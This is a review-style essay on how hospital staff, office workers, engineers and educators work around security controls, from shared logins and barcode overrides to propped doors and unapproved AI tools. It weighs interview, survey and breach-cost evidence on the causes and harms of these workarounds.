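More recent interviews also point to shortages. Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, spoke to 26 people at three German hospitals and one American one. Some wards had too few computers, and staff shared login details to avoid repeatedly logging out and in. One interviewee, usually the first to arrive in the morning, had to wait three to eight minutes for the machines to start. At night, IT support dealt only with emergencies, so staff wrote notes on paper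 and typed them in later, often after their shift. Senior clinicians had recommended the interviewees, who had been involved in introducing these systems and so probably understood them better than most of their colleagues. If even they shared logins, lack of training is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Bypassing barcode checks on medicines

Barcode scanning protects patients from the wrong medicine. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer gives a warning if they don't match the doctor's order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied such systems at five US hospitals. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals.

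The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they did things in the wrong order, recording a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, they did something unauthorised, such as turning off the audible alarm. Some nurses put spare copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, supply cupboards or their own belts. The computer then confirms that the nurse has scanned the right barcode, even if the nurse gives the medicine to the wrong person.

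The 31 causes ranged from emergencies and inadequate staffing to flat batteries. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. On some medicines, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. Some computer carts did not fit through the door, and scanning could mean waking a patient.

In the month of logs, nurses recorded a medicine without a confirming scan in 10.3% of 307,698 cases and overrode the patient check in 4.2% of 142,203 cases. These rates do not measure how often nurses chose to skip a check. For about three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the only explanation was that the item would not scan, and 60% of the patient overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband. The rates also miss some of the worst workarounds, since scanning a spare wristband barcode on a door frame appears in the log as full compliance.

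The scanners did prevent mistakes. In a later year, the same four hospitals recorded 23,828 warnings that apparently led staff to change the medicine or the patient. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in the month covered by the logs. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but nurses seem to have overridden the system about 19 times for every warning that led to a change. They might easily come to regard the scanner as an obstacle and stop noticing its correct warnings.

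More recent observations suggest that the problem has persisted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises a study by Mulac and colleagues, who watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines at a Norwegian hospital. The nurses departed from the barcode policy in more than half of the observations. An observer can see departures that never appear in a log, so this doesn't mean that compliance was worse than in the American hospitals.

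Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed nurses using electronic medication systems during 91 full or partial shifts at two Australian hospitals. The fieldwork probably took place around 2010, judging by the ethics approval numbers. Nurses were supposed to take a computer on wheels to each bedside, but often left it outside when a patient had an infection, so that it would not carry bacteria to the next room. To check the medicine without it, some memorised the details or wrote them on paper, and sometimes a colleague read them out from the door.

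For some medicines, a second nurse had to watch the patient receive them. At one of the hospitals, the second nurse had to enter a username and password to confirm injections. At the other, the first nurse typed the second nurse's name. The researchers saw pairs of nurses sign while preparing a medicine, and then one of them took it to the patient alone. Even the password check shows only that a second nurse was at the computer, not that she saw the patient get the medicine.

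### What patients gain and lose

These workarounds mainly save staff time. One doctor told Boonstra and colleagues that entering a patient's details properly had taken two hours, and writing them down would have taken ten minutes. Debono and colleagues heard that nurses on a ward known for avoiding workarounds often worked through their breaks and stayed late. Patients can benefit too, when a nurse lets them sleep or a doctor approves a medicine by phone. But in the Dutch study, the benefits staff expected were mostly for themselves. Patients presumably benefit when staff have more time for them, although none of these studies measured whether anyone was treated sooner.

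The 2015 paper by Koppel and colleagues is subtitled "You Want My Password or a Dead Patient?", but it describes no case in which a login delay killed anyone. The most serious injury it describes came from a workaround. A doctor who could not find a drug in the hospital's list typed the order into a text box that other staff did not see, and the patient lost half his stomach. An emergency is a good reason to use whichever session is open, but a weaker reason to leave one open all day. Staff did this at two Swedish hospitals described in *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine*, where everyone used the same login to the patient registration system.

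Open sessions can also harm patients directly. Koppel and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors ordered medicines for the wrong patient because they did not realise the computer was still showing somebody else's record. The Swiss survey collected 65 reports of staff selecting or managing the wrong patient's record, including a medicine prescribed for the wrong person because old windows had stayed open. Such mistakes can be fatal. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes staff who did not try to revive a patient in cardiac arrest because they had opened another patient's record and followed its "do not resuscitate" order. Neither source attributes these mistakes to a shared login, and a doctor can easily make the same mistake with his or her own windows, so nobody knows how much of the danger comes from sharing.

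The damage shared logins do to the audit trail is more certain. *Meeting user needs in national healthcare systems*, a study of English community pharmacies, found that the first person to log in typically left their smartcard in the computer until they went home. In *A Qualitative Exploration of Workarounds*, staff at English mental health hospitals also acknowledged that colleagues might use a computer under another person's login, though one called it "totally illegal". Stronger login methods don't always help. At one large hospital in the 2015 study, death certificates required a doctor's thumbprint, but the reader could recognise only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed all the certificates.

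A false entry can cause problems even if nobody has done anything wrong. If a junior doctor orders a test from a colleague's account, the laboratory may phone the colleague with an urgent result. Lending a login is also risky for the lender, who, as one Dutch doctor pointed out, cannot know whether somebody will use it again. Nurses in the Australian study believed that managers tacitly expected them to break some rules but would not support them if something went wrong, and one said she would be "hung out to dry".

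The privacy risk is harder to judge, because most people who borrow a login probably look only at the records they need, but some look at others. In 2019, the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga Hospital in The Hague €460,000 after more than 80 employees bypassed the access rules to open a well-known patient's file. Boonstra and colleagues cite this as a consequence of workarounds, though few of those employees are likely to have needed the file for their work. Investigators could presumably count them only because they had not all used the same login.

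## Propped doors, shared files and engineers' shortcuts in companies

Deadlines can lead office workers to break security rules. One team at a large energy company needed information while a colleague was on long-term sick leave, and without it the company would not have won a £6 million contract. An employee quoted in Kirlappos's thesis said the team knew the risks of sharing a password but had to do it.

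Several studies of workarounds draw on interviews at this company, which had offices in Britain and the United States. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 of them in the 2014 paper that first described shadow security. The interviewees worked in departments such as customer service, finance and network maintenance, in junior and lower to middle management posts. They had answered an item in the company newsletter, and each received the equivalent of $40 for an interview of about 50 minutes. The chief information security officer had promised that nobody would identify them or follow up what they said. Volunteers may care more about security than their colleagues, or have more complaints about it.

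All 118 knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Some also kept an eye on each other. One had a colleague who turned people's screens upside down if they left them unlocked.

### Why people who cared about security broke the rules

Fifty-three interviewees said that a security measure had blocked their primary task, and 43 had done something the rules did not provide for. For example, the email filter rejected some documents that people needed, so they asked the sender to change the file extension. One employee called this "the first trick that was taught to me", which suggests that newcomers learned it as part of the job. Another 37 people wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and tried to keep the paper safe.

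Thirty-eight staff also said that slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. Reporting a problem could seem pointless too. One employee objected when the company gave a contractor a laptop that still held a director's files, and concluded that nobody listened to such warnings.

Line managers were left to decide who could have access to what and to tell their teams what counted as safe. None of the three managers interviewed had received security training. They cared mainly about getting the work done, and some approved of workarounds or took part in them. One employee shared a password with a senior manager so they could keep using the same emergency log. A team with a manager like this can develop its own version of the policy and follow it in good faith.

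Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, argue that companies are complicit in such behaviour because they reward productivity and rarely carry out the punishments they threaten. They mention another company where any breach of the main security rules is officially grounds for instant dismissal, and which would have to dismiss half its workforce every month if it enforced this rule.

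Their paper sorts employees' reasons for not complying into three groups. Some found compliance too burdensome, some saw no point in it, and some could not comply, for instance because the company's encrypted memory sticks were too small for their files. The people who saw no point often misunderstood the danger, so an easier control might not have changed their behaviour.

The paper also reports that half of employees shared passwords to get colleagues into systems quickly, and that 53% put sensitive data on personal, unencrypted memory sticks. The paper describes 126 interviews, but these results come from a subset. Kirlappos's thesis gives the same percentages for just 30 people, so they seem to represent 15 and 16 employees. In the 2014 analysis of all 118 interviews, the researchers counted only 13 people who used colleagues' accounts because official access was slow. That is fewer than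 the 15 in the much smaller sample, so the totals depend heavily on how the researchers classified people's answers. The totals are evidence that password sharing was familiar in the company, but not of how many people did it.

### From a slow request to a borrowed login

Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, used the company's interviews to trace what happens when someone lacks permission to open a file or system. Bartsch (2012), in *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational*, gives the details. Of the 118 interviewees, 75 mentioned a problem with permissions. A typical failure goes like this:

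1. An employee asks for access. For a shared folder, this meant filling in forms and getting approval from a line manager and from whoever was responsible for the folder. Some people did not know whom to ask, or what to ask for.
2. The request waits. One new team member got access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.
3. A colleague helps by lending an account or sending the file. Interviewees mentioned circumventing permissions 58 times. Password sharing accounted for 21 of these mentions, and sending documents by email or on a disc for 12.
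4. The loan becomes routine. People who expect a long wait stop asking for access, and some teams prepare spare accounts for temporary staff.

Part of the delay comes from the number of people involved. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators who managed access to files or buildings, and found that the people who decide on access are not the ones who carry out the decision. An approved request may therefore have to wait for someone else to act on it.

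Borrowing a login solves the problem for one person on one day. A successful request for access would change the permission, and might alert the folder's owner that other people in the same job need the folder too. If everyone borrows logins instead, the owner has little reason to think anything is wrong, and the next newcomer has the same problem.

The energy company had two systems for sharing documents, which allows a rough comparison of slow and fast approval. Shared folders used the forms described above. On SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, an employee who could not open something clicked a link that emailed the person in charge of the site. Bartsch counted 59 mentions of trouble with the procedure for shared folders and 29 for SharePoint, and people mentioned circumvention less often for SharePoint. But SharePoint drew more complaints about the quality of decisions,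 23 compared with 9 for shared folders. The people in charge of SharePoint sites often had no training, and some found it awkward to refuse a colleague.

The counts don't measure how much people used each system, but they suggest that quick approval also carries a risk. Employees who get permission too freely don't need workarounds, but they can open files that the company meant to keep from them.

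The researchers surveyed more than a thousand of the company's employees to find out whether such behaviour went beyond the interviewees, using invented situations based on the interviews. In one, the employee was going away and had to leave someone else in charge of granting access. Of 865 people, 53% chose to leave their password with a trusted member of the department, and 18% with a temporary secretary. Because all four answers broke the rules, the survey can show which workaround people preferred but not how many would have used one.

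In another situation, a group urgently needed files that some members could not open because the permissions were wrong. The most popular answer was to email the whole archive to the group. Respondents rated this the second riskiest of the four options, so they knew it was risky. Only 8% chose to share a login. *Productive Security* (Beautement, Becker and colleagues, 2016) presents such surveys as a way to study security behaviour across a large workforce, although they measure only what people say they would do.

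### Where home-made security fails

Shadow security can provide real protection. Of the 30 employees in the smaller sample, 16 took precautions with laptops that the security policy did not require, such as locking them in the boot of the car or hiding them before leaving the house. Employees who shared passwords said that only people who ought to have access should get them. If employees kept to this, the files stayed within the right group, although the company could no longer tell who had opened each file.

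Most people understand how a thief might steal a laptop from a car. They have more trouble with dangers they cannot see, as these examples from the company show:

| What staff did | What they were guarding against | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files from an ordinary memory stick after copying them | Somebody opening the files later | Software can often recover deleted files |
| Tried a downloaded file at home before bringing it to work | A file that would damage their work computer | Malware may cause no visible problems |
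| Relied on a Windows password to protect files on a laptop | Somebody else logging in | A thief can read an unencrypted disk without logging in |
| Locked a list of passwords in a desk drawer | A passer-by seeing it | Anyone who opens the drawer gets every password |

The employee with the locked drawer probably also kept a laptop in it, and admitted on reflection that this was "probably not too clever".

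Deleting a file usually just marks its space on the memory stick as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. An employee who deletes files to be safe therefore has no reason to suspect that they are still there. Encryption would have protected the files if the stick got lost, but official encrypted sticks were hard to get. One employee complained that the addresses of the people who had to approve orders were years out of date. Another borrowed a colleague's encrypted stick and said that these usually came with the password on a Post-it note.

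The researchers later interviewed staff at a second organisation, where some of the tools were better. *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015) describes more home-made measures there, probably based on the 82 interviews that Kirlappos's thesis reports under the name "Company B". Forty-three of the 82 said quick access to systems reduced the need to share passwords. This supports the idea that slow approval encourages sharing, although the two companies must have differed in many other ways.

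Company B had also given its staff a password manager. Thirty-eight interviewees said it reduced the need to write passwords down, but 52 said it did not work with every system they used. They wrote down the remaining passwords and protected them in their own ways, such as encrypting the document or always carrying the notebook. The remote connection worked well, so people had less reason than at the energy company to keep files on their laptops. But they had too little network storage, and some made backups on personal drives, not all of them encrypted. Many also shared files by email or through outside services such as Dropbox, a form of shadow IT.

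### Holding the door for a stranger

Like putting a Styrofoam cup on a hospital sensor, propping a door open for one person's convenience removes the control for everyone until somebody notices. In 2007, a tester from the British security consultancy NTA Monitor got into a company's building through a back door left open for smokers, according to Schneier on Security's *Real-World Back Doors* (2007). The smokers presumably didn't want to unlock it each time they came back.

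Tailgating, or following an authorised person through a secure door, is harder to explain in this way. The person in front has already unlocked the door and saves no time by holding it open, but they avoid the embarrassment of asking a stranger for identification. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to try to break in, writes for IBM that people are polite and say nothing even when they know the visitor does not belong. In terms of the earlier inequality, the burden of complying is mostly social, so a faster card reader would make little difference.

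Testers have many stories like this. Rapid7 (2019), a security company, describes one who had secretly copied an employee's badge but did not need the copy because two people leaving the building held the door open. Rapid7 (2023) describes another who entered a laboratory through a door that had not fully closed and reached others by tailgating. The people in the fifth-floor laboratories did not question the tester. Companies that sell these tests have an interest in publishing their successes, and the stories do not show how often employees stop a stranger.

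Employees give conflicting answers about whether they would challenge strangers. In the energy company's survey, 359 people considered what they would do about visitors without badges who were slipping through the entrance barrier. Of these, 57% said they would confront the visitors and take them back to reception, and 34% said they would tell security. In the 30 interviews, however, only five people said they would challenge a stranger in the office, while nine thought there was no need because someone must have checked visitors at the entrance. Some of the difference may arise because the survey described people who were obviously breaking the rules, and because it is easier to claim on a questionnaire that one would confront someone.

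In *Physical location of smart key activators*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues (2018) had students pretend to work for the building's management and visit 116 academics at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The students asked to measure each person's electronic office key, then said that the measurement had reset it and offered to take it downstairs to be reactivated. Sixty-eight people (58.6%) let the student take the key. None of the 116 tried the key in the door to check whether it had stopped working.

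Those who handed over the key worked an average of 26 metres from a reactivation point, and those who refused worked an average of 27 metres from one. The researchers had expected people who worked further away to be more willing, since the offer would save them a longer walk. Some who handed over the key said they had wanted to help solve the problem or had found the story convincing. These academics were tricked and did not knowingly circumvent a control, and the walk was only a small burden. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who let strangers past a lock are trying to save effort.

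The evidence on doors therefore consists mostly of interviews, surveys and tests. Counting propped doors on repeated walks round ordinary offices, as the hospital researchers did with unlocked computers, would better show how common they are.

### Shortcuts by people who run the systems

Engineers can often change a control instead of working around it. Bartsch describes a composite character called Nicole, who develops and administers a company's applications. Managers consult her about permissions because she knows how the systems work, and she often effectively makes the decision, although she does not know all the relevant policies. If someone like Nicole is in a hurry, she can give a colleague far more access than the job requires.

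Administrators may also share one powerful account. This is convenient when several people take turns dealing with faults, because whoever is on duty can get into every machine. But changing the password means telling the whole team and updating any program that uses it, so people may put it off when somebody leaves. An interviewee at the energy company said that five or six people still had a password after leaving the business or moving to another part of it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University heard from workers with the opposite problem, whose former colleagues had changed the password to a shared account after quitting or being fired.

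Programs need credentials too. A program that copies a database every night has to log in when nobody is there to type a password, and the quickest solution is to write the password into the code. Anyone who can read the code can then get into the database. Deleting the password later may not help, because programmers normally keep old versions of the code. It is safer to store the password in a separate, protected system and have the program fetch it when needed. But if getting access to that system takes a week, an engineer who wants to test the program today has much the same reason to take a shortcut as an office worker who borrows a login.

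Automatic checks can also be a nuisance. A program may refuse to connect to a server because the server's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, has expired. Switching off the check removes the error, but the program will then also accept an impostor. An engineer who switches the check off during testing may forget to switch it back on, and the program will still appear to work normally.

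Many software teams require a second engineer to review each change before it goes live. If the only available reviewer is busy, the author may ask for a quick approval and the reviewer may give it without reading the code. The record then looks the same as it would after a careful review, much like the second nurse's signature in the Australian hospitals. (Engineers who use AI agents have a new version of this problem, since the agents may ask for approval many times a day.)

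It is less clear how often and why engineers take these shortcuts than it is for office workers. The energy company's interviewees included IT staff, but Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse did not report their answers separately. One employee said he carried two company laptops, an unlocked one so he could install software for technical work and a locked one for everyday tasks. This kept him within the rules, but the researchers warn that people in his position may get tired of carrying both and do everything on the unlocked one.

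## Unapproved software and AI tools at work

The energy company employee with two laptops kept one unlocked so that he could install software. Many online tools don't need installing, so a teacher can set up a quiz on a website, or an engineer can paste a report into ChatGPT, without asking anyone. This takes less effort than borrowing a password, which somebody has to lend.

### How an unapproved tool takes hold

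Shadow IT usually begins with a task that the approved tools handle badly. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed senior staff at Australian infrastructure operators, one of which still had databases from the 1980s. Old and poorly connected systems made it hard to combine information, and employees often found public AI tools more capable.

Employees could ask for something better, but they might wait a long time. One interviewee said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles could not take advantage of a new technology. Another pointed out that an approved tool would cost the company money. Public tools are often free. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey covering 47 countries, found that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and 42% used tools from their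 employer. In the earlier inequality, W is almost zero, while C could be years without a suitable tool.

The tool then spreads by recommendation. *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 375 American educators who had used tools their institutions did not provide. Of these, 290 had found tools through professional peers and 141 through administrators or supervisors. A colleague can tell a teacher that an app works well in class, but probably doesn't know where it stores students' data.

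After a while, people come to depend on the tool. Sixty-two of the educators distrusted at least one of their apps but kept using it, for reasons such as having no suitable alternative or having built it into their work. In 478 cases, students had to register for the app with their school or university login. A teacher who gives up such an app may have to rewrite lessons and move a whole class to something else, so obeying the rule takes much more work than it would have before the teacher adopted the app.

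Habit can have the same effect even if there is nothing to move. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes research by MIT's Project NANDA, which found that employees who got used to personal AI tools became less tolerant of their company's tools. One of the Australian interviewees said staff were already using ChatGPT when the policy arrived, and that the "inertia" had continued.

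AI agents may speed up this process. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out, for example by running commands or changing files. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) argues that an unapproved agent leaves behind scripts and add-ons that are also unapproved, and that some of these can create more. In its model, which is presented as an argument rather than a measurement, growth becomes exponential once such tools multiply faster than the organisation retires them. As an invented example, suppose that each tool leads to an average of 0.2 new ones a month and the IT department removes 10% of the total a month. The total then grows by 10% a month and doubles in a little over seven months. If the department removed 30% a month, the total would shrink.

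### Obstruction, convenience and ignorance

Employees who knowingly use a tool without the required approval do so for different reasons. Some request the tool, get no answer and use it anyway because the approval requirement obstructs their work. Others prefer ChatGPT to the company's assistant because they use ChatGPT at home. Faster approval would help the first group but might make no difference to the second.

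Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, based on an October 2025 survey, suggests that convenience matters more than a complete lack of approved tools. Asked why they used unapproved AI, 41% of respondents said they were used to it in their personal lives, and 28% said their company did not provide an approved option. However, some of the 41% may also have had an unmet need, because an approved tool may be too limited for the job.

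Surveys seem to conflict on whether employees know the rules. In 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), only 4% of people who had downloaded apps without checking with IT said they did so because they didn't know they needed to check. But in the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees who used AI said they had used it at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Both results could be true, because an employee may know that new software needs approval but be unsure whether a website counts as software. A security chief quoted by 1Password similarly says that people don't really think of tools in a browser as apps.

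Employees may also use unapproved AI without adopting a new tool. The Australian interviewees described suppliers switching on AI features in software the organisation had already approved. Nobody had assessed the new features, and staff tried them out to see what they did.

### Unapproved apps in schools and universities

Kelso and colleagues surveyed the 375 educators in October and November 2024. Of these, 251 taught in schools and 124 in higher education. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and accepted only those who said they had used shadow IT. The survey therefore can't show how many educators use it.

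The educators listed 494 different apps, with 1,373 mentions in total. The total partly reflects the survey's design, which asked everyone for three to five apps. The number of different apps is more informative, because each additional app may mean another company holding data about students. The quiz app Kahoot! was mentioned 60 times, and ChatGPT and Google Classroom 55 times each. Only 24 educators gave security or privacy as a reason for choosing an app, although the group scored highly on concern for other people's privacy.

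In this study, shadow IT meant any tool that educators had acquired themselves rather than received from their institution. Institutions may allow tools they don't provide, so some of these apps probably broke no rule. Kelso and colleagues also surveyed 21 administrators. Only three said their institution clearly prohibited shadow IT, while thirteen said their institution decided case by case.

Only about 32% of educators in schools and 25% of those in higher education, 110 people altogether, were aware of a policy on such tools. All the administrators said that their institutions published their policies online, but many teachers had evidently not read them.

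Of the 110 who knew of a policy, 22 admitted breaking it, which is one in five of that group and 6% of the whole sample. One of them said the institution offered no workable way to use new technology, a clear case of obstruction. Another said only that many people, "like myself, ignore the rule". The true number is probably higher, since some people will not admit to breaking a rule. But the other 265 had not heard of any policy, so ignorance probably accounts for more of the rule-breaking than defiance does.

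A better official tool would not necessarily have helped. Of the 117 educators who chose their own app even though their institution offered an alternative, most said they knew their own app better or found it easier to use, or that the institution's tool was outdated or badly maintained.

Seven of the 21 administrators had recommended unapproved tools. One said the tools met niche needs that the official platforms could not, or gave instructors a free option. Kelso and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on companies, where administrators try to prevent shadow IT. The contrast may be less sharp than that, because managers at the energy company also approved of workarounds. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* also reports a survey of American employees by the news site Cybernews, in which many said their managers knew about their unapproved AI tools and supported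 their use. The 21 administrators are too few to establish a rate, and only two worked in schools, but a teacher who hears about an app from an administrator has good reason to think it is allowed.

### Shadow AI in critical infrastructure

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied organisations with much stricter rules. Between December 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 32 people from 27 Australian operators in communications, energy, and water and sewerage. Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to manage security risks and report cyber incidents. The operators also need records of what their staff and systems have done.

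Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations said that staff used unapproved AI. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" did. Employees mostly used it to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and help with code. Some interviewees thought that executives' enthusiasm for AI had encouraged this, because staff took it as permission to experiment.

The estimates came mainly from executives and senior managers, who were guessing about what other people do. Some had better evidence. One organisation's logs showed a huge volume of documents going to ChatGPT. Another's monitoring software, which looks for sensitive data being sent out, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, though an alert doesn't prove that anything confidential left the network.

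None of the interviewees knew of any unapproved agents. They described people typing questions into a chatbot and reading the answers. But some said that developers ran AI models before seeking approval, and that employees had built their own systems for searching documents with AI. Managers typically found out about these systems only when their builders wanted to share them, so an employee who ran an agent and told nobody could easily have gone unnoticed.

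Later evidence suggests that unlisted agent tools are common among software developers. Canale and Soulis (November 2026) cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developers' computers. About half the developers had installed at least one MCP server, an add-on that lets an AI tool reach files, databases or other programs, and the vendor found such add-ons outside employers' central inventories. The study does not contradict the interviews, because an add-on can be missing from an inventory without being forbidden, and these developers did not necessarily work in infrastructure. But it suggests that shadow AI in late 2026 may no longer be limited to chatbots.

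Agents are also hard to find. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that looks for connections to AI services and other traces, such as installed software and settings. In their tests, a scan caught an intermittently running agent about one time in three, so an organisation could still have agents even if a scan finds none.

### Why surveys of shadow AI disagree

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in September 2026 that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The figure comes from Microsoft's survey. Other companies have published much lower figures, including the security firm BlackFog (reported in IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026) and the computer maker Lenovo (reported in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no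 employer training*). In the table, the quoted wording comes from the Melbourne survey itself, and the other rows follow the published descriptions of each result.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Sample | Behaviour counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | KPMG sells advice on managing AI | 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers | "Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% of employees who use AI |
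| 1Password, 2025 | Password and access management | 5,200 desk workers in six countries | Having used AI applications the company had not bought or approved | 27% of employees |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | AI tools for workplaces | 2,003 UK employees | Having used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| BlackFog, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, January 2026 | Software that stops data leaving a company | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with over 500 staff | Using AI tools at work that the employer has not approved | 49% |
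| Lenovo, reported by Help Net Security, 2026 | Computers and IT services | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations | Using AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | Between a fifth and a third |

In the Melbourne survey, 44% of workers who use AI said they had broken an AI policy, including some who did so only rarely. The result is often misreported as 44% of 48,000 people, but Gillespie and colleagues, who ran the survey, say the workplace findings come from more than 32,000 workers. Since 27% of workers never used AI intentionally in their jobs, the share of all workers who had broken an AI policy would be about 0.73 × 44%, or 32%. Breaking an AI policy is also slightly different from using shadow AI, because an employee can break a policy by putting confidential data into an approved tool.

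The widest gap between surveys is for the UK in 2025, when 1Password found that 28% of employees had used unapproved AI tools and Microsoft found that 71% had. 1Password surveyed only people who work at desks, but that should if anything have raised its figure. The word "consumer" in Microsoft's survey may have led respondents to count any public chatbot, even if their employer had no objection to it.

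Microsoft's figure also looks high compared with the Melbourne survey, in which no more than 66% of UK employees had intentionally used any AI at work, approved or not. Use may have grown quickly in the following year, or Microsoft's sample may have included unusually many AI users.

It isn't always clear what counts as unapproved. In BlackFog's survey, 34% of respondents used free versions of tools that their company had approved, which people could reasonably classify as approved or unapproved. Measurements taken on computers have the same problem. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on corporate devices, but some of their employers may have allowed it.

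The share of companies with unapproved AI use is higher than the share of employees who use it, because a company counts if even one employee does. Project NANDA reported that staff at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools. If 27% of employees use unapproved AI and those employees are spread randomly across companies, about 96% of ten-person companies will have at least one user. Managers may not notice, though. Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (2026) describes a poll of 500 British managers, directors and executives in which only 48% knew or suspected that employees in their organisation used unapproved AI.

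Some employees hide their AI use for reasons that have little to do with security. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* says people may see using AI as cheating or worry about looking lazy. Canale and Soulis note that 61% of respondents in the Melbourne survey had avoided revealing when they used AI. Anonymous surveys reduce such concealment but probably don't eliminate it.

Almost all the sponsors benefit if employers worry about shadow AI. Microsoft's announcement quotes its UK chief executive saying that only "enterprise-grade AI", which Microsoft sells, provides what employees want with the security their employers need. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), a brochure that uses the Melbourne results, ends with a list of KPMG's services. The sponsors' interests are a reason to check each survey's wording and sample, but they don't prove that the sponsors inflated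 their figures. 1Password, which sells security software, reported one of the lowest figures. Without Microsoft's result, the surveys suggest that between a fifth and a half of employees use unapproved AI, and that the lower part of that range is more likely for the workforce as a whole.

### What is known about the harm

Three of the 21 administrators in the education study described security incidents involving shadow IT. The most serious was a breach at AudienceView, a ticketing platform. An organisation affiliated with one administrator's institution had bought the product outside the institution's procurement process, and the affiliate handled the breach notifications.

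The unapproved purchase did not necessarily cause the breach, since attackers can also break into approved suppliers. A review might have led the institution to reject AudienceView or give it less data, but AudienceView might also have passed. The clearer harm from skipping procurement was that the institution lost the chance to set contract terms in advance, including what the company had to do after a breach.

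Shadow AI can expose information without any attacker. At one of the Australian operators, staff shared code containing personal information with an AI tool, which was a privacy breach. At others, staff uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and drafts for regulators. Interviewees knew of no serious consequences, and some called the incidents minor because no customer data was involved. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think this underestimates the risk. An engineering drawing contains no personal data, but it could help someone plan an attack on a water system.

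The best-known estimate of the cost of shadow AI comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which studied 600 organisations that had suffered breaches. One in five reported a breach involving shadow AI. Organisations with a high level of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach, about 15% of the worldwide average cost of $4.44 million.

IBM's comparison can't establish its conclusion that shadow AI was "driving up" costs. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may also be larger, hold more data or have weaker security, any of which could make a breach more expensive. According to IBM, 63% of the organisations had no policies for managing AI or preventing shadow AI, and an employer that neglects AI policy may well neglect other precautions. The causation could also partly run the other way, because an expensive breach leads to a longer investigation, which is more likely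 to uncover unapproved tools that had nothing to do with it.

The $670,000 figure also reflects how much shadow AI a company has, whether or not shadow AI caused the breach. If a thief uses a stolen password to break into a company with a lot of shadow AI, the cost still counts towards the average for companies with high shadow AI. The Journal of Accountancy article wrongly says that a breach costs $670,000 more if shadow AI causes it than if approved AI does. Because IBM studied only organisations that had suffered breaches, its data can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

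In IBM's 2026 report, the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But as more employees use AI, more incidents will involve it even if it doesn't contribute to them. A better estimate of shadow AI's effect would compare similar organisations, or trace how the attacker got in or the data got out in each breach.

### Whether bans work

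In 2023, Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The case is now mainly of historical interest. It shows why a company might impose a ban, but not whether employees stopped using the tools or switched to using them on their phones.

In the Melbourne survey, 67% of employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools. The figure was 56% where a policy guided the use of AI, 38% among people unsure whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. The report suggests that outright bans may be ineffective.

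This doesn't follow, because the percentages apparently cover only people who use AI. Employees who obey a ban stop using AI, so they aren't counted. Of the employees who never used AI at work, 14% said this was because the tools were not approved or allowed. The 67% rate under a ban is about twice the 33% rate with no policy, so a ban that cut the number of AI users by more than half would still result in fewer people uploading material.

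There are other explanations too. Companies with more sensitive information are probably more likely to ban AI, and their staff have more of it to upload. Only 6% of employees reported a ban, so their companies may be unusual in other ways. Employees may also learn from a policy to recognise sensitive information, and so report uploads that people elsewhere would not think to mention.

The one Australian operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular, before it offered an alternative. Early blocking may have worked because staff did not yet depend on the tools. However, the operator could only report what it had observed, and blocking a website on the company network does not stop employees from using it on their phones.

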